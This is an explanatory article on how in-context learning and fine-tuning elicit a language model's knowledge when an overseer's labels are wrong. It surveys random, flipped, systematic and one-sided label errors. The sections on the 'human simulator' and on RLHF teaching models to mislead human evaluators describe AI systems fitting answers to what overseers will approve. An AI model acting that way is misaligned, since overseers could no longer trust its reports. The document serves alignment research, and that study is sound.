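# In-context learning and fine-tuning as ways to elicit a model's knowledge when supervision is wrong

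## What does it mean to elicit knowledge from a model, and how can the supervision be wrong?

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when its developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting pretrained model, also called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Its developers have not yet trained it to answer questions truthfully, and its answer to a factual question depends a good deal on the kind of document the question appears to come from. *Latent knowledge* is information the model has learned and could use to answer correctly, whether or not it does. *Elicitation* means getting the model to use that information.

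To elicit an answer from a model, someone normally has to show it what is wanted with labeled examples. The person or weaker model that supplies the labels is the *overseer*. Overseers make mistakes, and make more as tasks get harder. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes two consequences: models that imitate the mistakes a person would make, and models that generate false claims that people rate highly.

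Base models show a gap between what they know and what they answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked base versions of Meta's Llama 3 to judge, among other things, whether solutions to maths problems were correct and whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true. Without examples, the models often did no better than guessing, even with a carefully optimised prompt. With *gold labels*, meaning labels taken to be correct, they did much better. A model also outperformed humans at deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators got 60 percent of the test pairs right, while a model with gold labels got 80 percent. On the 48 pairs they labelled as training examples, the annotators got only 53.8 percent right, which is close to chance. Anyone who used those labels to supervise the model would be giving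 it examples less accurate than the judgements it can make itself.

### The two routes

*In-context learning* puts the labelled examples in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the vocabulary still in use. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt contains a small number, for GPT-3 usually between 10 and 100. Each worked example, an input together with its label, is a *demonstration*. Here is a prompt with one demonstration, in a format close to the one Wen and colleagues used:

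```
Claim: Bats are blind.
I think this claim is False

Claim: Copper conducts electricity.
I think this claim is
```

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the user takes whichever of "True" and "False" is more probable as the answer. The demonstration about bats affects that answer only by being in the text. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in pretraining that determine how the model responds to a text, so deleting the demonstration restores the model's original behaviour exactly.

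*Fine-tuning* uses the same labelled example to change the weights. The input is now "Claim: Bats are blind. I think this claim is", and the target is "False". Suppose the model gives "False" a probability of 0.25, perhaps because people so often write "blind as a bat". The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

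$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{False}) = -\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$$

Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) describes as the standard procedure for fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \ell$$

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇ℓ for the slope of the loss with respect to them, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one step, the probability of "False" might be 0.30 and the loss 1.20. If the overseer had labelled the claim "True", the step would have made the right answer less likely. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The changes to the weights persist after the examples are gone.

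### Eliciting and teaching

In-context learning and fine-tuning can each raise a model's accuracy either by drawing out an ability the model already had or by teaching it one it lacked. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats in-context learning as a way to activate what the model learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues were more cautious, and chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it has seen before.

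Zero-shot accuracy can't settle whether a model has a capability, because a latent capability and an absent one can look identical until somebody tries to elicit it, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Roughly, they explain that elicitation can take very little data because the examples only have to identify a task the model can already do. Suppose the model could be doing any of eight tasks, such as judging truth, judging grammar or guessing what most people believe. If a single labelled example fits only one of the eight, it removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the task, even though the label is just a choice between two words.

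Teaching has no such shortcut, because the examples must carry the content. Donoway and colleagues measure how much content gets across with a quantity they call excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - nL$$

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first training label just before it trains on that label, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second just before it trains on that one, and so on up to the *n*th. *L* is the finished model's average loss on a new example, so the subtracted term is the total loss that model would have on *n* new examples. The difference measures the information in the labels that is useful for new cases. If the labels are coin tosses, a well-calibrated model's loss is one bit per label both before and after training, so the difference is zero and the model has learned nothing that generalises. Random labels can still show that the answer should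 be "True" or "False", which may be part of why they often do little harm in a prompt.

Some of the better evidence for elicitation is how few examples it can take. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned models on a true-or-false version of MMLU, an exam benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects. With only ten gold-labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent accuracy. Ten examples are too few to teach that much material, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Even 1,024 gold examples did not reliably elicit the knowledge in the smaller Llama 3 8B, though the same number elicited most of the knowledge in the 70B version. Mallen and Belrose caution that GPT-4o-mini had already had further training after pretraining, which may have made its knowledge especially easy to elicit on this exam.

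When a model has to learn a task from its labels, each wrong label gives it false information. But if the labels only have to identify the task, a fair number can be wrong without harm, as long as the set as a whole still indicates the right one. The danger is that wrong labels together clearly indicate a different task.

### The human simulator

An overseer who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. The reward usually comes from a second model trained to imitate human judgements. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a 7-billion-parameter model arguing for one of them. RLHF made evaluators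 approve the model's answers more often, but the answers became hardly any more correct. When the reward model was trained on judgements of this same task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of its answers before and 65.1 percent after.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already described this worry in theory in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do that well it has to represent what is actually happening, including any tampering with the camera. The owners want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. To do this, they add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and train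 it on cases that people have watched and labelled.

Two different reporters could do well in that training. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever the person is right. If a thief has put a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

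When the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the direct translator's answer differs from the label and incurs a loss, while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and incurs none. So training favours the simulator if the labels contain any errors. Perfect labels would not remove the problem, because the two reporters would then have equal loss and nothing in the data would favour the honest one. Christiano and colleagues regard this tie as the harder problem. They think label errors can probably be managed, for instance by penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or by rechecking the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the result. But they still think the error rate should be well below one in 10,000 if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter.

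The same two terms are still used for language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a model that may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs are fitted to what an evaluator can observe.

This argument seems right about what the loss function rewards, but it does not establish what a network will learn from a limited number of examples and training steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels copied some of the errors but still ended up more accurate than the labels. How much harm the overseer's errors do depends heavily on whether they are easy to predict.

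### Kinds of wrong label

The table shows four statements about bats and copper, with the labels an overseer might give them under each kind of error. The random column shows one possible run of coin tosses.

| Statement | Truth | Random | Flipped | Systematic | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bats are blind. | False | True | True | True | True |
| Bats can see. | True | True | False | False | True |
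| Copper conducts electricity. | True | False | False | True | True |
| Copper is a gas at room temperature. | False | False | True | False | True |

*Random labels* are picked by chance from the allowed set, regardless of the input. With two possible labels, about half are right. An overseer who makes scattered errors is therefore a milder case than one who labels everything at random. For example, replacing 60 of 100 correct labels with coin tosses gives 30 wrong labels on average.

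*Flipped labels* mark every true statement as false and every false statement as true. They contain as much information as the correct labels, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it and recover every right answer.

*Systematic errors* follow a pattern that a model could learn. The overseer in the table follows the saying about bats but is otherwise reliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built twelve datasets with such errors because they wanted somewhat plausible mistakes rather than negation or noise. In their addition task, the overseer accepts a sum exactly when its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false. The pattern need not resemble a human belief. For example, one of the synthetic overseers that Burns and colleagues tried mislabels the longest examples.

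*One-sided labels* are all the same. They can come from an overseer who approves everything, or from a perfectly accurate overseer whose examples all happen to be of one kind. Canavan and colleagues give the example of screening for malicious code, where nearly all the available examples will be harmless, and they test training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the command sequences are safe. In the 100 percent set, every label could be correct, but "always answer safe" would fit the labels as well as an understanding of malicious code would.

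### One hundred statements

Suppose an overseer labels 100 statements as true or false and gets 30 wrong. Thirty of the statements assert or deny a popular misconception, and the other 70 are about ordinary matters. The model has learned the truth about nearly all of them, and it has also learned from human writing what people commonly believe.

- **Version A:** the 30 wrong labels are scattered at random over the 100 statements.
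- **Version B:** the 30 wrong labels fall on exactly the statements that touch a misconception.

The overseer is 70 percent accurate in both versions, so a model that always answered truthfully would match 70 of the 100 labels in either one. The rule "answer as most people would" matches all 100 labels in version B but only about 58 in version A. Those 58 are the 49 or so ordinary statements with correct labels and the nine or so misconceptions where a random error happens to match the popular view.

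### Measuring the result

The obvious measure is accuracy against the truth on new statements that were not in the prompt or training data, but accuracy alone can mislead because it doesn't show whether a model is a human simulator. Suppose the same overseer labels 100 new statements, again with 30 errors, and two models each get 70 right. The first is a human simulator and copied all of the overseer's answers, while the second was right on all 30 statements that the overseer got wrong and made 30 unrelated mistakes on the other 70.

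*Agreement with the overseer where the overseer is wrong* therefore serves as a separate measure. It is 100 percent for the copying model and zero for the other. With only two possible answers, it equals the model's error rate on those 30 statements.

*Performance gap recovered*, which Burns and colleagues introduced, places a result on a scale between the overseer and the best that the model could have done:

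$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the overseer's own accuracy, "result" is the accuracy of the strong model trained or prompted with the overseer's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model with gold labels. If weak is 60 percent, result is 75 percent and ceiling is 90 percent, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the strong model did as well with the overseer's labels as with gold labels, 0 means it did no better than its overseer, and a negative value means it did worse than its overseer.

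The ratio becomes unstable when the overseer is nearly as good as the ceiling, because the denominator is then close to zero. Mallen and colleagues had this problem with a version of the measure that replaces accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. On their dataset about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the recovered gap ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 across methods. A PGR figure is therefore hard to interpret without the floor and ceiling accuracies. Measuring the ceiling also requires gold labels, which no one has for questions that people cannot answer, so experimenters use questions whose answers they know and a deliberately weak or artificial overseer.

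## Does in-context learning ignore wrong labels?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the gold labels in a prompt with random ones usually lowered performance by only a few points. They concluded that correct demonstrations "are in fact not required". The small drop is close to what we would expect if a prompt only has to identify a task that the model can already do. If their conclusion were right, an overseer's mistakes in a prompt would do almost no harm, but later experiments support a much narrower claim.

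### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues used six language models: GPT-2 Large and MetaICL (774 million parameters each), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion), and GPT-3 (175 billion). MetaICL is a copy of GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks laid out as demonstrations.

They scored each model in two ways, which makes 12 set-ups. The usual *direct* method takes the most probable label as the answer. The *channel* method works in reverse. For a film review, it puts "positive" or "negative" first and checks which label makes the review more probable.

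The test covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech detection and 10 for multiple-choice tasks. The two largest models ran on only six datasets, to save money. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. In a financial news dataset, the sentence "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" has the gold label "neutral", which a random draw might replace with "negative".

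Nearly all the set-ups lost between 0 and 5 points when random labels replaced gold ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL lost less than one point. Adding more than eight demonstrations barely improved performance with either gold or random labels, which is odd if the model uses the examples to learn which label goes with which input.

Because random labels are often right by chance, Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. MetaICL still kept 92 percent of the improvement it had gained from demonstrations in classification, and GPT-J kept 97 percent in multiple choice. In classification, however, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points. It still did better than with no demonstrations, but a loss that large is hard to reconcile with ignoring the labels.

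### What a demonstration contributes

If correct labels matter so little, demonstrations must help for some other reason. Min and colleagues split a demonstration into four components and removed each in turn.

| Component | How they removed it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input-label mapping (which label goes with which input) | Random labels from the allowed set | Loss of 0 to 5 points in nearly all set-ups |
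| Input distribution (the kind of text) | Random sentences from a news corpus as inputs, with random labels | Further loss of 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Label set (the words allowed as answers) | Random English words as labels | Further loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Format (each input followed by a label) | Inputs alone, or labels alone | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

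The format mattered a great deal. With direct scoring, MetaICL kept 95 percent of its improvement in classification even when the prompt paired random news sentences with random labels. When Min and colleagues deleted the sentences and left only the labels, much of that improvement disappeared. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports a similar result from testing whether a Mistral model could detect illicit promotion. The model did worse with 32 unlabeled examples than with none.

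Min and colleagues explain this by what the model learned in pretraining. It already associates favourable reviews with the word "positive", so the demonstrations only need to show that the task is to classify sentiment and that "positive" is one of the answers. They suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, in a strict sense of learning. They also conclude that in-context learning may fail when the model has not already learned the mapping from inputs to labels in pretraining.

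### Two measures of sensitivity

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They made 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the labels in the prompt correct and fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here *s* is the share of correct labels, and the slope β₁ is the *sensitivity*. With direct scoring, the sensitivity was 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. GPT-J's intercept was 0.291, so its line predicts an accuracy of 60.0 percent with every label right, 50.7 percent with an overseer who is right 70 percent of the time, and 29.1 percent with every label wrong.

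Their second measure, the *ground-truth label effect ratio* (GLER), compares the loss from random labels with the whole benefit of correct demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{\text{gold} - \text{random}}{\text{gold} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

A value of 0 means random labels did as well as gold ones, and 1 means they did no better than an empty prompt. Yoo and colleagues clip values outside that range. The accuracies below come from the full results in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, and the ratios are calculated from them.

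| Task | Model | Zero-shot | Random labels | Gold labels | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (TREC) | GPT-J | 21.6 | 28.1 | 49.2 | 0.77 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | GPT-J | 75.5 | 53.6 | 90.3 | 1 (2.48 unclipped) |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 84.9 | 88.3 | 0.24 |
| Medical question pairs | GPT-J | 49.5 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech on a forum | GPT-J | 89.5 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 0 (−1.83 unclipped) |

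On TREC, where the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the calculation is (49.24 − 28.08) / (49.24 − 21.60), or 0.77, so about three quarters of the improvement from the demonstrations depended on correct labels. On film reviews, GPT-J did much worse with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none, while GPT-NeoX lost only about three points.

I would not lean hard on any single cell.

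GPT-NeoX's score with random labels averaged 84.9, with a standard deviation of 11 points across five draws of demonstrations. A separate run with exactly half the labels correct, which is nearly the same condition on a two-label task, averaged 70.8.

### Why the averages looked flat

Sensitivity varied between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on hate speech, and an average over many datasets hides that variation. Min and colleagues themselves mention a gap of nearly 14 points between gold and random labels for GPT-J on financial news, while their average gaps range from 0 to 5 points.

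Some of the results in which wrong labels made no difference came from tasks that the model could not do at all. When GPT-J had to decide whether two medical questions meant the same thing, it scored about 50 percent with gold labels, random labels or no demonstrations. Corrupting the labels did not lower its accuracy because its accuracy was already at chance. Yoo and colleagues found that this was typical of datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that several of their direct set-ups did no better than guessing on many datasets.

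Channel scoring lowered sensitivity in both of Yoo and colleagues' main models. They suggest that predicting a whole review instead of one word makes a model rely more on its pretraining and less on the demonstrations. Even with this less sensitive method, GPT-J had lost nearly 10 points in the original experiment.

The measured effect of random labels depends on the metric. Min and colleagues measured classification with macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight however rare it is, while Yoo and colleagues preferred plain accuracy. On the hate speech dataset, switching from gold to random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16.5 points but its macro-F1 by only 3.9. Macro-F1 had little room to fall because GPT-J had hardly learned to recognise hate speech even with gold labels. It scored 80.5 on accuracy and 47.9 on macro-F1, while a model that always gave the most common label would score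 89.5 and 47.2. Most of the accuracy loss probably came from GPT-J following how often each label appeared in the prompt, since drawing labels at random makes a rare label common.

The 0.815 figure, the most dramatic evidence against Min and colleagues, is therefore weaker than it looks. Yoo and colleagues suspected this and reran four unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average sensitivity was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The pairing of inputs with labels also mattered on TREC. When they shuffled the gold labels among the demonstrations, which changes the pairing but keeps the frequency of each label, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 30.4 percent.

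### Later tests with noisy labels

Accuracy can also stay the same when the model's confidence changes. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They tested Llama 2 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. Where a model did better than guessing with gold labels, it almost always did worse with random ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, random labels lowered log likelihood on film reviews by an average of 0.51. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.54 would lower it by that much, and on a two-label task the model's answer would still be right.

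Kossen and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn a mapping it could not have seen in pretraining. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models to identify who wrote each one. All the Llama 2 models did better than guessing, and their accuracy rose with more demonstrations. The models may have already known how to compare writing styles, but only the labels in the prompt could show which style belonged to whom. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that in-context learning never uses the pairing of inputs with labels.

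An ordinary overseer gets only some labels wrong. For *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024), Kang, Song and colleagues changed between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in the pool they drew demonstrations from. The table shows accuracy at detecting hateful tweets when each prompt contained the ten examples most similar to the tweet being classified.

| Wrong labels in the pool | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
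|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7 | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| 20% | 60.1 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 30% | 58.8 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 52.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy fell by 0.31 to 0.34 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels, close to Yoo and colleagues' average. On paraphrase detection and five-way sentiment, the drop was 0.17 to 0.36 points. An overseer who gets 10% of labels wrong therefore does modest damage, but an error rate of 40% removes most of the benefit.

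Wrong labels may do more harm when demonstrations are chosen for their similarity to the test input. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, found that models tend to copy the labels of similar demonstrations. Liu and Wang (2023), in *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning*, found a related effect with GPT-J and a single demonstration. They selected examples that the model could already classify with high confidence, after correcting for the prompt's bias towards certain labels. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, these examples gave higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones when the labels were correct (83.7 against 61.8 percent), but lower accuracy when the labels were random (36.3 against 50.3 percent).

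Kang and colleagues tried to correct the labels before using them. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to read all ten demonstrations together and output corrected labels. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on hateful tweets from 63.7 to 70.2 percent, averaged across noise levels. But they trained the GPT-2 model on clean labels for a tenth of the data, and an overseer may not have clean labels if people can't judge the answers.

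Wrong labels also do less harm in classification because even a wrong label is one of the permitted answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, gave Llama 2 7B demonstrations with wrong free-text answers on tasks that included question answering and code generation. Performance fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Plausible mistakes did less harm than irrelevant ones, perhaps because a plausible mistake still shows what sort of answer the task needs. In one example, a demonstration gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of an organ, and the model then answered "Earth" when asked for the smallest unit of living things. When the demonstrations included wrong answers, eight generally did worse than two, so an overseer could not compensate for errors by supplying more demonstrations.

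### When random labels cost little

Long and colleagues offer one explanation for why wrong labels can seem harmless. They tested Llama 2 13B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5, all of which write free-form answers. Demonstrations can help such models choose from the permitted labels, word their choice so that the scoring program recognises it, and tell the categories apart. When they made every label wrong, the models became clearly worse at telling the categories apart, but kept to the permitted labels and wording as well as before. Most of the original benefit had come from keeping to those labels and wording, so the overall loss looked small.

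Long and colleagues think this may account for Min and colleagues' result. It probably can't be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues compared only the probabilities of permitted answers, so their models could not answer outside the set. The explanation is more persuasive for chat models in ordinary use, where an instruction listing the permitted labels helped about as much as demonstrations, and adding demonstrations to that instruction helped little.

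The original claim still holds in part. Random labels often reduce accuracy only slightly on a familiar task, when the label words, the inputs or an instruction already make the task clear. Yoo and colleagues found that more detailed prompts made models less sensitive to wrong labels without reducing accuracy. But when they replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary letters or numbers and kept the input-label pairings intact, the models did better than with random labels. The words no longer indicated the answer, so the models must have used the pairings. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) similarly reports that randomising labels "sometimes has limited effects", but that models can also learn new mappings and lose accuracy when the pairs are corrupted.

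The damage from wrong labels depends on the kind of errors as well as their number. In their work on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues compared two equally accurate sets of labels in long prompts to Llama base models. A model had produced one set, and the other was a gold set with errors inserted at random. The model-made labels always gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. Errors that consistently reverse the task can be worse than random ones, particularly for larger models.

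## Why do consistently flipped labels do more harm than random ones?

Consistently flipped labels follow a rule that is as simple as the correct one, so a model that can infer rules from examples may adopt the reversed rule and confidently give wrong answers. Random labels have no relationship to the inputs for the model to learn. On a two-label task with equal numbers of each label, random labels can at worst reduce a model to guessing, which gives about 50 percent accuracy on average, while flipped labels can push accuracy towards zero.

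### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities behind in-context learning. *Task recognition* means working out which familiar task the prompt contains and then doing it with knowledge from pretraining. *Task learning* means inferring a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

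$$p(y \mid x, \text{pairs}) = p(y \mid x, \text{inputs}, \text{labels})$$

where *x* is the new input and *y* its answer. Such a model makes no use of which label goes with which input, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change its answers.

Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately by giving models three kinds of prompt. Gold labels allow both recognition and learning, while random labels allow only recognition. In the third kind, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, so that only the pairing of inputs with labels could reveal the task. They reassigned the symbols for every prompt because models associated "0" with "negative". The tests covered 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

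With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by around 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels depended much more on scale. Small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their gold-label accuracy with only 16. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

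The gap between gold and random labels therefore widens as models grow, which helps explain why Min and colleagues, who mostly tested smaller models, found only a small gap. The two abilities may also hinder each other's development. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

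When labels are flipped, a model answers correctly if it recognizes the task and uses what it already knows, but incorrectly if it learns the labeling from the examples. So a model that is better at learning from a good overseer's examples is also easier for a consistently wrong overseer to mislead.

The distinction between task recognition and task learning is less sharp than it sounds. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might handle an apparently new mapping by relating it to something from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. This is roughly the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

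### The prompt as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that sentences in a document are usually related. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a *concept*. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, it has inferred the concept that the examples share.

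For a finite list of concepts, the model's answer is a weighted average:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each demonstration multiplies a concept's weight by the probability of that demonstration under the concept. Concepts that predict the demonstrations badly lose weight exponentially, until one concept dominates the average.

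Xie and colleagues prove that the model's error becomes as low as possible with enough examples, provided that the right concept differs enough from the others. The proof assumes that documents come from a simple statistical process called a hidden Markov model, that the language model has fitted its pretraining data perfectly, and that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining. Their experiments used a small artificial dataset, whereas real text is much messier and nobody has a list of the concepts in it.

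The effect of wrong labels depends on which task the model infers from them. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models in-context learning as a choice among tasks. With more examples, the model settles on whichever task makes them most probable. If the overseer's mistakes follow a pattern, that task can be "label things as this overseer does".

### Four flipped examples

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements of any model. Suppose a model considers two rules, "labels follow the truth" and "labels are flipped", and starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favour of the first. Under either rule, it expects 10 percent of labels to break the rule by accident. Its odds after seeing the demonstrations are

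$$\frac{p(\text{truth} \mid \text{labels})}{p(\text{flipped} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{p(\text{truth})}{p(\text{flipped})} \times \frac{p(\text{label}_1 \mid \text{truth})}{p(\text{label}_1 \mid \text{flipped})} \times \frac{p(\text{label}_2 \mid \text{truth})}{p(\text{label}_2 \mid \text{flipped})} \times \dots$$

A flipped label has a probability of 0.1 under the rule that labels follow the truth and 0.9 under the rule that they are flipped, so each one divides the odds in favor of the truthful rule by 9. The last column averages the two rules' predictions for a new input, weighted by these odds.

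| Flipped demonstrations | Odds that labels follow the truth | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 111 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 12 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.15 to 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.02 to 1 | 0.11 |

The first two flipped examples hardly change the answer, and the next two reverse it. The number needed to reverse it depends on the model's prior estimate of the label noise rate. With an estimate of 1 percent, two flipped examples would be enough, and with 30 percent it would take nine.

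A correct label multiplies the odds of the truth by 9 and a wrong label divides them by 9, so random labels cancel out on average. In an individual prompt, though, the odds tip against the truth if wrong labels outnumber correct ones by at least four, which happens in about 23 percent of prompts with 16 labels chosen by coin toss. An overseer who makes scattered errors on 30 percent of items is much safer, because every 100 labels include, on average, 40 more correct labels than wrong ones, which moves the odds strongly towards the truth.

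A third possible rule is that labels are coin tosses, again with starting odds of 1000 to 1 against. Seven right and seven wrong labels have a probability of 0.9⁷ × 0.1⁷ if labels follow the truth and 0.5¹⁴ if they are coin tosses, which is about 1,280 times higher. After 14 such labels, the coin-toss rule would be slightly more probable than the truth rule, and the model's answers would become less certain. Kossen and colleagues observed something similar in Llama 2 and Falcon models. With random labels, the models' predictions became more uncertain, and the damage grew as the prompt got longer. So random labels also do harm in a long prompt, but they do it by making the model uncertain, while flipped labels lead it to give wrong answers.

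### Misconceptions need even fewer examples

The same arithmetic applies to the overseer who gets 30 of 100 statements wrong. In version B, the wrong labels fall on exactly the 30 statements that involve a misconception, so the competing rules are "answer truthfully" and "answer as most people would". Suppose the odds start at only 10 to 1 in favor of the truthful rule, since repeating popular beliefs is a less strange rule than swapping the words "true" and "false".

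Both rules predict the same label for each of the 70 ordinary statements, so those correct labels don't change the odds. Each misconception divides the odds by 9. The first lowers them from 10 to 1.1 and the second to 0.12, so two misconceptions are enough to make the other rule more likely. A prompt with 16 of the 100 statements, chosen at random, has about a 98 percent chance of including at least two misconceptions.

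In version A, where the 30 errors are scattered at random, the model would see about 21 misconceptions with correct labels and nine with wrong ones. Each correct label multiplies the odds for truth by 9 and each wrong one divides them by 9, so these 30 misconceptions together multiply the odds by 9^12. The evidence points in opposite directions in the two versions, although the overseer is equally accurate in both. Checking a random sample of labels would reveal the overseer's accuracy but could easily miss this difference, unless someone also looked at which kinds of statement the overseer got wrong.

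### Do larger models follow flipped labels?

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei et al. (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. They used six two-label tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions. With only two possible labels, flipping half of the demonstrations' labels amounts to making them random, so the experiment covers both random and consistently flipped labels.

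Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often didn't fall below 50 percent even when every label was flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels to 22.5 percent with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7 percent, so the actual drop was about 84 percent of the drop from a full reversal. A larger model presumably has stronger prior associations with the word "positive", so it is more surprising that flipped labels can override them.

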